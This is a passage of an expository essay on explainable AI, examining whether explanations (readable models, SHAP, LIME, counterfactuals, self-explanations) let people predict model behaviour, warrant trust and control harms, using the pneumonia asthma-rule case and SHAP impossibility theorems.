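# Does explaining an AI system make its performance predictable and its harms controllable?

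## What is explained, what is predicted and what counts as control

An explanation of an AI system is information about why the system produced an output or how it works in general. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, already had a component for explanations (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, 2025). Machine learning made explanations more necessary, because a modern model derives its behaviour from data through anything from a few dozen to many billions of adjustable numbers. In the larger models, nobody can see from these numbers why a given input leads to a given output. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field of research that tries to make such models understandable.

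Supporters of the field hope that people who understand a system will be able to anticipate what it will do and keep it from doing unintended harm. Each of these hopes covers several abilities, which we need to distinguish before we can test either hope against evidence. A medical case helps to tell them apart.

### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s a research project trained several models to estimate a pneumonia patient's risk of dying, so that high-risk patients could be admitted to hospital and the others treated at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, an older and simpler statistical method. (AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived.) A less accurate model consisted of rules that people could read,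 and one of those rules was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains where the rule came from. Doctors usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The pattern in the records was real, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to admit would have sent home patients whose survival had depended on being admitted.

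Ordinary testing would not have exposed the fault, since the asthmatics in the test records had done well too. Somebody had to read the rule and know enough medicine to object. Deleting it from the rule-based model was easy. Nobody had seen an asthma rule inside the neural networks, but the researchers reasoned that networks trained on the same records must have learned it too. They knew several ways to repair that fault, but they worried about others they had no way of looking for, such as a similar pattern for pregnant women, so they rejected the networks and used logistic regression.

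### Kinds of explanation

The most direct kind of explanation is a model simple enough to read. About twenty years after the original project, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer type of readable model to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, with 46 features for each, such as age, temperature and blood values. Each feature has a curve that converts the patient's value into a risk score. The model adds these scores, ten terms for pairs of features, and a starting value of about −2.2, which corresponds to the average risk of roughly 10%. The total is the logarithm of the odds of dying. An age of 86 adds 0.35 and a fever above 41.5°C adds about 1, so if everything else is neutral, the total is −0.85, or a risk of about 30%. Anyone with a calculator can reproduce the output. A doctor can also see that the asthma term has the wrong sign and redraw it.

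The readable model lost little accuracy on these records. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression, which the old neural networks had beaten by about 0.02. Size is a bigger obstacle to readability. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, points out that an unwieldy rule list or a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Caruana and colleagues' second model, which predicts hospital readmissions, has more than 4,000 terms, of which they show only the top six for each of three patients.

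For models that nobody can read, researchers produce *post-hoc explanations*, which are made after the fact, often with a separate algorithm. A *feature attribution* scores each part of the input for its contribution to the output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a well-known attribution method. LIME makes many altered copies of a case, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple weighted sum that closely matches the model's outputs for similar cases. In the paper's illustration, a model diagnoses flu, and the doctor sees that sneezing and headache counted for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue counted against it.

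A *counterfactual* explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, the model would have recommended treating a patient at home if the patient's blood urea had been lower. There are usually many such changes, and whoever supplies the explanation can choose which to mention. Martens and colleagues imagine a bank that tells a rejected applicant about her income but not that the model would have approved a man. An explanation can also be a set of examples, such as earlier patients whom the model treats as similar to the current one.

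Language models can also produce *self-explanations*, which are their own accounts, in words, of why they gave an answer. These are fluent and easy to produce, but they are only more model output. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a paper on anticipating where AI systems succeed and fail, warns that language models can mimic human explanations without providing the real ones.

Other researchers study the network's internal workings, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one popular tool, the sparse autoencoder. It rewrites the network's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary, which researchers then try to match with concepts. They can test a match by strengthening or weakening a feature and seeing what happens to the output.

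### Faithful or merely convincing

An explanation is *faithful* to the degree that it reflects what actually determined the output, and *plausible* if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on distinguishing the two. They illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's reasoning. In the hospital, the model might score an asthmatic patient as low-risk, with an explanation that mentions her youth and normal temperature. Doctors would find this plausible, but it omits the asthma term, which made the difference in her score.

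Jacovi and Goldberg argue that users cannot tell by looking at an explanation whether it matches the model's reasoning, because anyone who could would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They think supposedly readable models need checking too. The check is trivial for the additive pneumonia model, because the curves are the computation. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation of a complex model to be completely faithful, since any approximation loses information, so they would rather ask how faithful an explanation is and for which inputs.

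An explanation may also fit every case examined so far and still be wrong. Lee and colleagues imagine a system for translating English into Spanish whose training texts mention no female doctors and no men who aren't doctors. One neuron activates for all the male doctors and makes the system choose the masculine article. The neuron might represent "doctor", in which case the system is assigning gender by profession, or "male", in which case it is doing nothing objectionable. Both readings fit the training texts, so different texts are needed to tell which is right.

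An unfaithful explanation can still be useful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in the input when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. The highlights don't show how the system reached its answer, but people would still do better with them, because highlighted punctuation looks like a poor reason for an answer and would make them suspicious.

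### Predicting the output and predicting whether it is right

Those imaginary users gain a sense of when the answer is wrong, but they are no better than before at guessing what it will be. Researchers separately measure how well an observer can predict a model's output, which they call *simulatability*. Lipton uses the word for a property of the model, that a person can step through every calculation in reasonable time. Experimenters mostly follow *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) and measure what people can do. In *forward simulation*, a person receives an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output, "regardless of the true output". In *counterfactual simulation*, as *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) sets it up, the person sees an input, the output and an explanation, and then predicts what the model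 will do with an altered input. The observer can also be a language model, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports tests with both people and language models.

*Performance prediction* means predicting whether a model's output will be correct or acceptable. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) write f(x) for the right answer to case x and g(x) for the model's answer. Someone simulating the model needs to know g, a doctor treating a patient needs f, and someone deciding when to distrust the model needs z, where z(x) is 1 if f(x) and g(x) differ and 0 if they agree.

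A person can have one of these abilities without the other. Given the additive pneumonia model, a clerk with no medical training could work out any asthmatic patient's score without knowing that it is dangerously low. A ward manager who has never seen the model's workings but has logged how patients fared may know that its advice is wrong for a third of patients from nursing homes. It recommends admitting some who don't need it and not admitting some who do, so she may still be unable to predict what it will recommend for the next one.

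Experiments can easily confuse the two. If a model is right in 90% of cases, a person who knows all the right answers but nothing about the model will correctly predict 90% of its outputs. Hase and Bansal therefore balanced their test cases between those the model got right and those it got wrong. Chen and colleagues argue more generally that most explanations derive from g alone, so they can teach a person about g, but the person also needs some knowledge of the task to infer f or z. This fits the asthma case, where the rule showed what the model did, but people needed medical knowledge to recognize that it was dangerous.

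It is also possible to predict a system's performance without explaining the system. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems, each with an average performance of 62.5%. One system's failures depend on how winding the road is and another's depend on fog, while two others fail in ways that don't depend on anything so simple. A passenger who knows how well the first system handles bends can decide when to ride in it without an explanation of how it steers.

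Whether an output is right also depends on what people use it for. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the unrepaired pneumonia model correct for actuarial use, where an insurer wants to know how asthmatics fare under the care they normally get. The model needs repair before people use it to guide treatment.

### Control over harm

Control over harm is the ability to prevent, detect, interrupt or correct harmful behaviour that nobody intended. The EU's AI Act legally requires much of this for systems it classes as high-risk. Under the human oversight rule in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people in charge of such a system must be able to notice anomalies, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. The high-risk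 rules apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for systems inside other products, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*.

No single person holds all these powers. The developer and the operator, here the hospital, are mainly responsible for prevention. The developer can remove the asthma term before the model is used on patients, and the hospital can refuse the model or exclude asthmatics from its use. Staff can detect harm when they see patients return sicker than they left, and auditors can search the decisions for illegal patterns. The doctor on duty can interrupt by overriding a recommendation, and the hospital can switch the system off. The developer is also responsible for correcting the model. Correcting a decision may start with the person it affects, who has to contest it. Lipton argues that an explanation helps with this only if it makes claims that could turn out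 to be false and there is some way to change the decision when they do.

Some forms of control don't require an explanation. A stop button works on a system that nobody understands, and the pneumonia team's refusal to use the neural networks was also prevention, though a blunt kind. Removing the asthma term while keeping the rest of the model does require an explanation, because somebody has to know that the term is there.

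### The chain from explanation to less harm

The case for explanations as a safety measure comes down to five claims, each of which can fail:

1. The explanation is faithful. Martens and colleagues give the example of SHAP, a popular attribution method, which in its approximate form can name two different sets of important features when it runs twice on the same case.
2. A person understands it. A nurse who reads that asthma lowered the score may conclude that asthma protects people, and so mistake a fact about the model for a fact about the disease.
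3. The person predicts better. An explanation of one patient's score may hold only for patients very much like her, and it can leave the reader with an illusion of understanding the rest.
4. The person acts on the prediction. A doctor may suspect an error and follow the advice anyway, out of habit or because she lacks the time or the authority to do otherwise.
5. Harm falls. Caruana and colleagues mention that hospitals are dangerous places for patients with weak immune systems, so a doctor who distrusts the model and admits everybody will hurt some of them.

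Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) give a similar list in *Why do explanations fail?*, but they count an explanation as successful only if the model's prediction is also accurate. That is a strange condition if the purpose is safety, since the asthma rule was worth reading because it was wrong.

A broken link does not always prevent a good result, either. The highlighted commas help without being faithful, and a developer who deletes the asthma term does not have to predict any patient's score. Success at one link is therefore weak evidence of success at the others. The pneumonia case covers only part of the chain, because Caruana and colleagues tested their model on 4,352 stored records and did not measure deaths on a ward that used a repaired version.

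### Why proponents expect the chain to hold

The optimistic argument is that the model has learned from more cases than most doctors will ever see, the doctor knows things that are not in the records, and an explanation lets her check the model against what she knows. Ribeiro and colleagues support this with two cases where accuracy figures were misleading. In one, taken from earlier work, patients' ID numbers happened to correlate strongly with the diagnosis in both the training and the validation data. The model would have looked excellent, but a list of influential features would have revealed the problem immediately. In the other, a classifier distinguished Christian from atheist newsgroup posts with 94% accuracy on held-out posts, partly by using header words such as "Posting", which had nothing to do with Christianity or atheism.

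Baker and Xiang (2023), in *Explainable AI is Responsible AI*, go much further and conclude from a literature review that explainability is the foundation of fairness, robustness, safety, privacy and accountability. This seems too strong, because an auditor can compare a model's error rates for men and women with no explanation of the model. Explanations may therefore help with fairness without being its foundation.

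Lee and colleagues argue more carefully for analysing a model's internal workings. Two models can score the same on a test while one reasons soundly and the other uses a shortcut that will fail when conditions change. Someone who knew the mechanisms could repair the second model, detect when it gives a right answer for a bad reason, or work out before release which inputs would make it fail. But claims about mechanisms have to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Lee and colleagues concede that many current claims don't meet these requirements, because changing one internal feature often alters several behaviours, and a change that works on one input may fail on a similar one.

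## Trustworthiness defined as the ability to anticipate performance

Researchers who develop explanation methods often give trust as their reason. In *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021) quote a dozen papers that say so explicitly. But more trust is not always better. A hospital that trusted the unrepaired pneumonia model would have sent asthmatics home. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) try to define the kind of trust that explanations should produce. They say people trust a system in order to anticipate what it will do when they have something to lose.

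### Vulnerability, contract and capability

Jacovi and colleagues begin with a common definition from sociology, in which one person trusts another if she expects him to act in her best interest and is willing to be vulnerable to his actions. The purpose of such trust is to make other people's behaviour predictable enough to work with them.

A person is vulnerable to an AI system only if they could lose something because of its behaviour and they realize this. A loan officer who uses a credit-scoring model is vulnerable because an inaccurate score can lead to a default. If she already knows whether the borrower will repay, or nothing depends on the score, trust is not involved. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that experiments which only ask people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measure neither trust nor trustworthiness.

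*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* replaces "acting in someone's best interest", which is too vague a standard for a machine, with a *contract*, the behaviour that the person trusts the system to maintain. A contract might be to give correct answers, protect privacy or avoid discriminating by race. It also depends on context, because a medical model may be correct for patients like those in its training data and unreliable for others. The paper quotes Robert Hoffman, who studies trust in machines and is sure that his word processor will cope with simple documents and crash on long ones, so asking whether he trusts the program in general would make little sense.

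A system is *trustworthy* to a contract if it can maintain that contract. A person trusts the system if she perceives it as trustworthy to that contract and accepts being vulnerable to its actions. Distrust, as opposed to having no opinion, means believing that the system may break the contract and refusing to be vulnerable to its actions.

Strictly speaking, trustworthiness is a capability of the system, and anticipating its performance is the user's goal in trusting it. A model that could keep its contract would be trustworthy even if nobody knew about it. People can also trust a system without being able to anticipate its performance, as when an untrustworthy system has impressed them.

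### Warranted trust and a test for it

Trust is *warranted* if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose a company builds an accurate model with an attractive interface, and a user trusts the model because of the interface. Her trust is unwarranted even though the model performs well, since she would also trust a bad model with the same interface.

To test whether trust is warranted, an experimenter can measure how much people trust a system, change its real quality, and measure their trust again. The experimenter can make the system worse, improve it, or even replace it with one that is always right. The more people's trust changes with the system's quality, the more of that trust was warranted.

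Tim Miller, who worked on the 2021 paper, complains in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) that most studies of explanations do nothing like this. They usually ask participants to rate their trust and count an increase as a success, without knowing whether the increase was warranted. In one design he recommends, participants use explanations to learn about two systems, one of which the experimenters have secretly made worse, for instance by adding random noise. Participants then choose which system will do each of several further tasks, without seeing its output first, and they lose something if they choose badly. A good explanation should lead them to choose the better system more often. The experiment needs a comparison group with a different explanation, or none, because people can also tell the systems apart by noticing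 mistakes.

People's choices are better evidence here than their ratings of trust. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) warn that measures of trust do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately.

Successfully anticipating a system's performance does not prove that trust in it is warranted. A person may predict well from something that usually accompanies quality, such as a polished interface, and then fail when a poor system has one too. Jacovi and colleagues therefore consider tests of simulatability useful but dangerous to rely on alone. These tests also examine one output at a time, and some contracts cannot be checked that way, since a single loan decision does not show whether a bank treats two groups equally.

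### A model that is right half the time

To show what trust in correctness involves, Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that chooses between two answers and is right 50% of the time. Its errors may follow a pattern, even though its accuracy is no better than a coin toss and seems to give nobody a reason to trust it to be correct.

In a hypothetical example, a bank uses a model to predict which of 1,000 loan applicants will repay. Half the applicants are salaried, and the model is correct for 90% of them. The other half are self-employed, and the model predicts that all of them will default. Nine in ten would in fact repay, so the model is correct for only 10% of this group. Overall, it makes 450 + 50 = 500 correct predictions, an accuracy of 50%.

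A loan officer who knows only the model's overall accuracy cannot tell whether a particular prediction is right. Once she learns the pattern, she can expect the model to be right about salaried applicants and wrong about self-employed ones, and she will be correct in 450 + 450 = 900 cases. The model's accuracy is still 50%, but she can now use its predictions for the salaried applicants and assess the others herself. Because there are only two possible answers, she could also reverse the model's predictions for self-employed applicants and make 900 correct decisions. With three possible answers, she would know that the model was probably wrong about a self-employed applicant, but not which of the other two answers was right.

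Suppose the bank also has a second model, which is right 80% of the time for both groups, with no discernible pattern in its errors. The officer's best strategy is to expect it to be right every time, and she will be correct in 800 cases. The first model's correctness is therefore easier to anticipate, even though that model is less accurate. It is also more useful to somebody who knows the pattern in its errors, but much worse for everybody else.

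Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trust in a model's correctness means the user has access to the patterns that separate its correct answers from its incorrect ones, rather than trust in its general performance. This brings trustworthiness close to the ability to anticipate when the model will be correct. They later return to this example and describe explanation as a way of creating trustworthiness, because it reveals previously hidden signals.

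That seems to credit the model with something that belongs to the officer. If the bank let the model approve loans automatically, half its decisions would still be wrong, however good the explanation. The model and an officer can reach 90% together if the officer knows the pattern and is allowed to act on it.

Kästner and colleagues deliberately combine the two ideas, calling a system trustworthy to a person if it works properly and the person would be justified in believing that it does. In their example, a new system for detecting cancer may be trustworthy to the engineer who understands it in detail but not to an oncologist who has no insight into it. Under Jacovi and colleagues' definition, it would be trustworthy to both or to neither. If justification is part of trustworthiness, an accurate explanation can make a system more trustworthy without changing its behaviour. This use of the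 word is legitimate, but someone who hears that explanations improve trustworthiness may easily assume that they reduce the system's mistakes.

The loan example also doesn't show that anybody needs an explanation, because the bank could find the same pattern in its repayment records. Jacovi and colleagues mention that calibrated probabilities, which are confidence figures that match how often the model is right, can have the same effect. An explanation might not be enough either, since it could show that the model treats having no employer as a sign of default without showing that most self-employed people repay their loans.

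### Trust from reasoning and trust from testing

Jacovi and colleagues distinguish two sources of warranted trust, which they illustrate with doctors. A doctor who cites respectable studies for a recommendation earns *intrinsic* trust, which comes from the reasoning. Trust is *extrinsic* when it comes from observed behaviour, such as a long record of correct diagnoses or a degree from a place known for rigorous examinations.

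An explanation produces intrinsic trust only if the user understands the system's true reasoning and that reasoning matches her prior idea of good reasoning on the task. The first condition fails if the explanation is unfaithful or she cannot follow it. The second can fail even when the first is met. A layperson can trace every branch of a small decision tree for an expert task without knowing whether the branches make sense, so she gains no intrinsic trust. A modest expectation may be enough, though. A user who is sure that the number of commas in a text is irrelevant to the answer can at least check that the model ignores it.

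When the reasoning conflicts with what the user knows, the user should distrust the system. Doctors who objected to the asthma rule reacted this way, and Jacovi and colleagues count warranted distrust as a success because it allows people to use a system despite its flaws. But this depends on how accurate the user's prior beliefs are. Someone who wrongly thought that asthma protects people from pneumonia would have found the rule reassuring.

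Extrinsic trust is essentially trust in an evaluation. The evidence can be an expert's opinion, records of the system in use, or a test set (a collection of cases with known answers). Records from real use are the most realistic, but nobody controls which cases occur, and the right answers may never become known. A test set can target a particular contract, for example by comparing a model's performance on two large groups of people of different races. But its cases may not resemble later ones.

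Extrinsic trust requires both a trustworthy system and a trustworthy evaluation, meaning one that only a system capable of keeping the contract could pass. Testing on the stored pneumonia records did not meet that standard, because a model that sent asthmatics home would have passed.

Jacovi and colleagues think explanation is uniquely suited to giving ordinary users intrinsic trust. But most people affected by a medical system will never read its explanations. If a specialist reads them and vouches for the system, the patient's trust is extrinsic, because she relies on the specialist's word.

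### Reliability without explanation

If good testing can warrant trust, it is not clear why anybody should insist on an explanation as well. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that doctors can do without one. They imagine a system that calculates chemotherapy doses by a process no human can follow. A doctor is justified in believing that a dose is right, they say, because a reliable process produced it. Their name for this position is *computational reliabilism*, and they list four kinds of evidence for reliability:

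- verification and validation, which compare the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data;
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result reflects core features of the model or is an artefact of, say, a poor simplification;
- a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations;
- the judgement of experts.

They also argue against explaining a black box with a second program. The user has to believe that the second program describes the first correctly, and she usually cannot inspect the second one either. This is a serious objection to post-hoc explanations, but it is much weaker against the additive pneumonia model, which people can read without a second program.

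Medicine offers some support for the reliabilists. *The Allure of Simplicity*, a philosophical paper on opaque models, describes their reasoning as a consistency argument that doctors should judge models by the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Treatments also need testing even when there is a convincing explanation of why they work. Doctors performed radical mastectomies for decades on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false.

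But a reliable system can become unreliable when conditions change. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, describe a cancer system that has learned to diagnose a serious form of the disease in doubtful cases from one postal district, because a factory there is poisoning people. Five years later the factory has closed and the extra risk has gone, but the system still makes severe diagnoses. Some patients have unnecessary surgery, and nobody notices, because a surgeon who removes a harmless tumour never finds out that it was harmless. Véliz and colleagues think only randomized controlled trials would expose the overtreatment. An explanation could help in a way that a track record cannot, because if the hospital knew that the system relied on the postal district, the factory's closure would be a reason to test it again.

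Véliz and colleagues also worry that a recommendation for chemotherapy may contain a judgement about how much pain a longer life is worth, and that the patient and doctor cannot question this judgement if they cannot see it. They point out an inconsistency in Durán and Jongsma, who reject transparency as a requirement for justified belief but elsewhere call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability.

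Durán and Jongsma limit their claim to belief, not action. In one of their examples, an algorithm detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately. Others would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Both groups can accept the prediction and say they are putting safety first. Explaining the prediction would not settle their disagreement.

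Another difficulty is that a user cannot tell from an algorithm's overall reliability whether it is wrong in the case in front of her. *From understanding to justifying*, which applies computational reliabilism to forensic evidence, allows for occasional errors as long as the algorithm is reliable overall. Lipton suggests that trust might also depend on which examples a model gets right, which may matter to people deciding whether to hand over control. If trust were only confidence that a model performs well, he argues, a sufficiently accurate model would be trustworthy and there would be no reason to interpret it.

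Suppose a doctor and a model each make ten errors in the same 100 patients. If they get the same ten wrong, the hospital loses nothing by letting the model decide alone. If the model errs only where the doctor would have been right, keeping her as a supervisor may always be an advantage. Lipton would call the model trustworthy in the first case, in the sense that giving it control isn't expected to make results worse. This is a useful test of whether to hand over a task, but an odd measure of safety, because the doctor would miss all of the model's errors in that case.

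### The argument that opacity rules out trust

Other writers hold that nobody can properly trust a system that nobody can explain. Scientific American's *How Can We Trust AI If We Don't Know How It Works* presents this view for a general audience. The essay starts from the premise that trust is "grounded in predictability" and gives the example of a self-driving car that must either hit a child or swerve and perhaps injure its passengers. It argues that a human driver could explain the choice afterwards, but nobody can find the reason for the car's choice among trillions of parameters, so the car does not meet the predictability requirement for trust.

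A system can be predictable even when it is unexplained, which this argument overlooks. The ward manager, for example, can use her log of outcomes to anticipate how the system will perform. An explanation may also be of little use for prediction, just as a driver's account of an accident may not help much in predicting what the driver will do next time.

A philosophical version of the view does not depend on prediction. *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, a paper on clinical judgement, illustrates it with a bridge and a colleague. People rely on a bridge, which can fail, but they trust a colleague, who can betray them because he has made commitments. An algorithm has no commitments, so the philosopher Hatherley concludes that it can be reliable but never trustworthy. In reply, the paper cites Ferrario and colleagues, who define trust in a medical algorithm more thinly, as relying on it with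 less monitoring and control of whatever makes it reliable. Jacovi and colleagues keep the word "trust" because people attribute intentions to AI, whether or not it has any. The dispute matters for the ethics of blame, but it changes little for a doctor about to give a dose of chemotherapy, who needs grounds for expecting the dose to be right whether she calls her attitude trust or reliance.

In 2025, philosophers still disagreed about whether people can appropriately trust opaque AI systems. Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, holds that they can if they have good enough evidence from past cases. Ning Fan replied that opacity disqualifies such systems from being trusted, and Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, finds Baron's case stronger than Fan allows. A review of the medical debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence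 explainability*, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

### Predictable harm and welcome surprises

Trustworthiness must mean more than predictability, because a terrible system, such as a lending model that rejects every woman, can be predictable. The Scientific American essay adds a moral requirement, saying that people expect others to act both as predicted and as they should.

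Jacovi and colleagues can answer this with their idea of a contract. The user wants to anticipate that the system will keep its contract, but here she can anticipate that it will break its contract not to discriminate. Her ability to predict the model gives her warranted distrust, which is valuable because a regulator or a bank can act on it before the model discriminates against more women.

The answer works only if somebody has chosen the right contract. Lipton gives the example of a model that forecasts crime to help a city allocate its police. The city might trust it to forecast accurately, but not to account for racial bias in its training data or for the effect of sending more officers to heavily policed neighbourhoods, so the model could meet one contract while violating another. Jacovi and colleagues therefore insist that developers state their contracts explicitly, and they suggest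 the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI as a source of useful ones. Even an explicit contract can be contentious. No system can satisfy every formal measure of fairness, so a model that is trustworthy by one measure may be untrustworthy by another.

An opposite objection is that good systems are often surprising. A diagnostic system is most valuable when it finds an illness the doctor would have missed, and a doctor who could predict all its outputs would hardly need it.

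The doctor cannot predict which dose the chemotherapy system will recommend, but she may have good reason to expect it to be correct, and that is the contract she cares about. On a test of how well she can predict its output, the system would score poorly in exactly the cases where it recommends a better dose than she would. For some systems, predictable output is part of the contract. Other drivers need to know when a self-driving car will brake, so a car that braked at well-chosen but unpredictable moments would be dangerous.

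Surprising reasoning is a harder problem than surprising output. A system that uses knowledge its users lack will sometimes be right for reasons that no doctor would accept. Even a perfect explanation would then fail the second condition for intrinsic trust, and a sensible doctor who read it would distrust a correct answer. But she can't just defer to surprising reasoning either, because the asthma rule could have been mistaken for a valid reason that doctors didn't yet know.

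## Mathematical results on what explanations reveal about behaviour

Suppose a bank explains a loan decision with an exactly computed feature attribution, which shows the applicant how much her income counted. Several theorems, most of them about SHAP, address whether she can also work out from this explanation what the model would do if her income were slightly higher.

### What a SHAP score means

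SHAP borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats the model's input features as the players. The winnings are the difference between the model's output for one case and its average output.

Take a case x with d features. For any set S of features, let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in S keep their values from x and the others take values from a background dataset, usually the training data. The score of feature j is

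φⱼ(x) = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain j. The second bracket is the change in the average output when j's value becomes known. The first is a weight, which makes the score an average over all the orders in which the features could become known.

For example, the average risk a model predicts for pneumonia patients is 10%. For one patient, the prediction rises to 14% if only her age is known, to 12% if only her fever is known, and to 20% if both are known. Age adds 4 points if it comes first and 8 if it comes second, so its score is their average, 6. Fever adds 2 or 6, so its score is 4. The scores sum to 10, the difference between her 20% risk and the 10% average.

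Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive attribution method with three properties: the scores add up to the model's output, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

A positive score therefore means that the feature's value raised the output compared with the values in the background data. A higher value would not necessarily raise the output further, and the feature may have nothing to do with the right answer. *Explainable AI needs formalization* points out that SHAP and many other methods give non-zero scores to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the outcome the model is meant to predict. Suppose a model diagnoses an illness using a thermometer that reads too high in warm rooms, and corrects the reading by subtracting something for room temperature.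 Room temperature then gets a non-zero score although it has no connection with the illness.

### Same score, different behaviour

With a single feature, the only possible S is the empty set and its weight is 1, so the SHAP score is just f(x) minus the mean of f. Let x be the applicant's income on a scale from 0 to 1, with applicants spread evenly along it, and compare three models:

- f(x) = x
- g(x) = 0.25 below 0.5, and 1.5 − x from 0.5 up
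- h(x) = 0 below 0.5, and x from 0.5 up

The mean of f is 0.5. Under g, the poorer half of the applicants all get 0.25 and the richer half get 0.75 on average, so the mean of g is also 0.5.

| Model | Mean output | Output at 0.75 | SHAP score at 0.75 | Output at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| g | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| h | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.80 |

An applicant with an income of 0.75 gets the same output and the same score from f and g. If she earns a little more, her prospects improve under f and worsen under g. Under h, they improve by the same amount as under f, but her score is 1.5 times as large because h differs from f at much lower incomes.

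A score of zero can also mislead, because the feature may still affect the output. At x = 0.5, the score under f is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, although the output rises with every increase in income. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) describe a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to show that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. That conclusion may be true, but it does not follow from the scores.

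### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that pairs like f and g exist for a very wide range of questions about a model's behaviour near a case. Their theorems cover every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output. It is *linear* if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score its own function would get alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients, a popular method for neural networks that adds up the model's slope along a straight line from a baseline input to the case.

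The theorems rest on two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around its present value, and some of the background data lie outside the range the user is asking about. Second, for any behaviour the user might ask about within that range, the model's class must contain models that behave that way there and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption.

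Now let a user decide between two hypotheses, for instance that the output rises with income or that it falls. She may use any rule she likes, including a random one, as long as it depends only on the attribution. Call the rule's *specificity* its lowest chance of being right over all models for which the first hypothesis is true, and its *sensitivity* the lowest chance over all models for which the second is true. The main theorem is that

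specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

for every such rule. Tossing a coin already achieves a sum of 1.

The example shows the main idea of the proof. Both f and g have a score of 0.25, so any rule that uses only the score must answer "rises" with the same probability p for both. It is right about f with probability p and about g with probability 1 − p, which add up to 1. In the general proof, Bilodeau and colleagues choose the model's behaviour near the case, then adjust the model elsewhere until its average output gives the required score.

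This is a worst-case result, and one unfavourable pair of models is enough to prove it. A bank might use a model for which positive scores almost always go with rising outputs. The theorem shows only that the applicant can't count on this without knowing more about the model.

Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at less contrived models. In one family of simple curves, axⁿ − x with a drawn from a bell curve, the sign of the score disagrees with the direction of the slope in more than a quarter of cases, under a mild condition on the background data. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and explained 20 test cases per network. To measure a feature's actual effect, they raised and lowered it by as much as a tenth of its range and recorded the outputs. They then tried to infer from the attributions which direction raised the output and whether the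 output was especially sensitive to the feature.

SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and plain gradients, which use only the model's behaviour near the case, did much better on some tabular datasets and no better than chance on others. On images, every method was near chance. I would put less weight on the image results, because each "feature" was a single pixel and hardly anyone wants to know about one pixel. The tabular results are harder to dismiss, because the networks were small but otherwise ordinary.

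### Asking the model, or using a simpler one

Bilodeau and colleagues' proposed solution is to state the question precisely and then run the model to answer it. If the applicant wants to know the effect of a tiny change in income, she needs only the slope at 0.75, which is +1 for f and −1 for g. If she wants to know about an income of 0.80, the bank can run the model with that value.

Checking a whole range takes more runs. Suppose the question is whether any change in a feature of up to δ would move the output by at least ε, and suppose the output can change at most L times as fast as the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues describe a test that tries n random values in the range. It never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with probability

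1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

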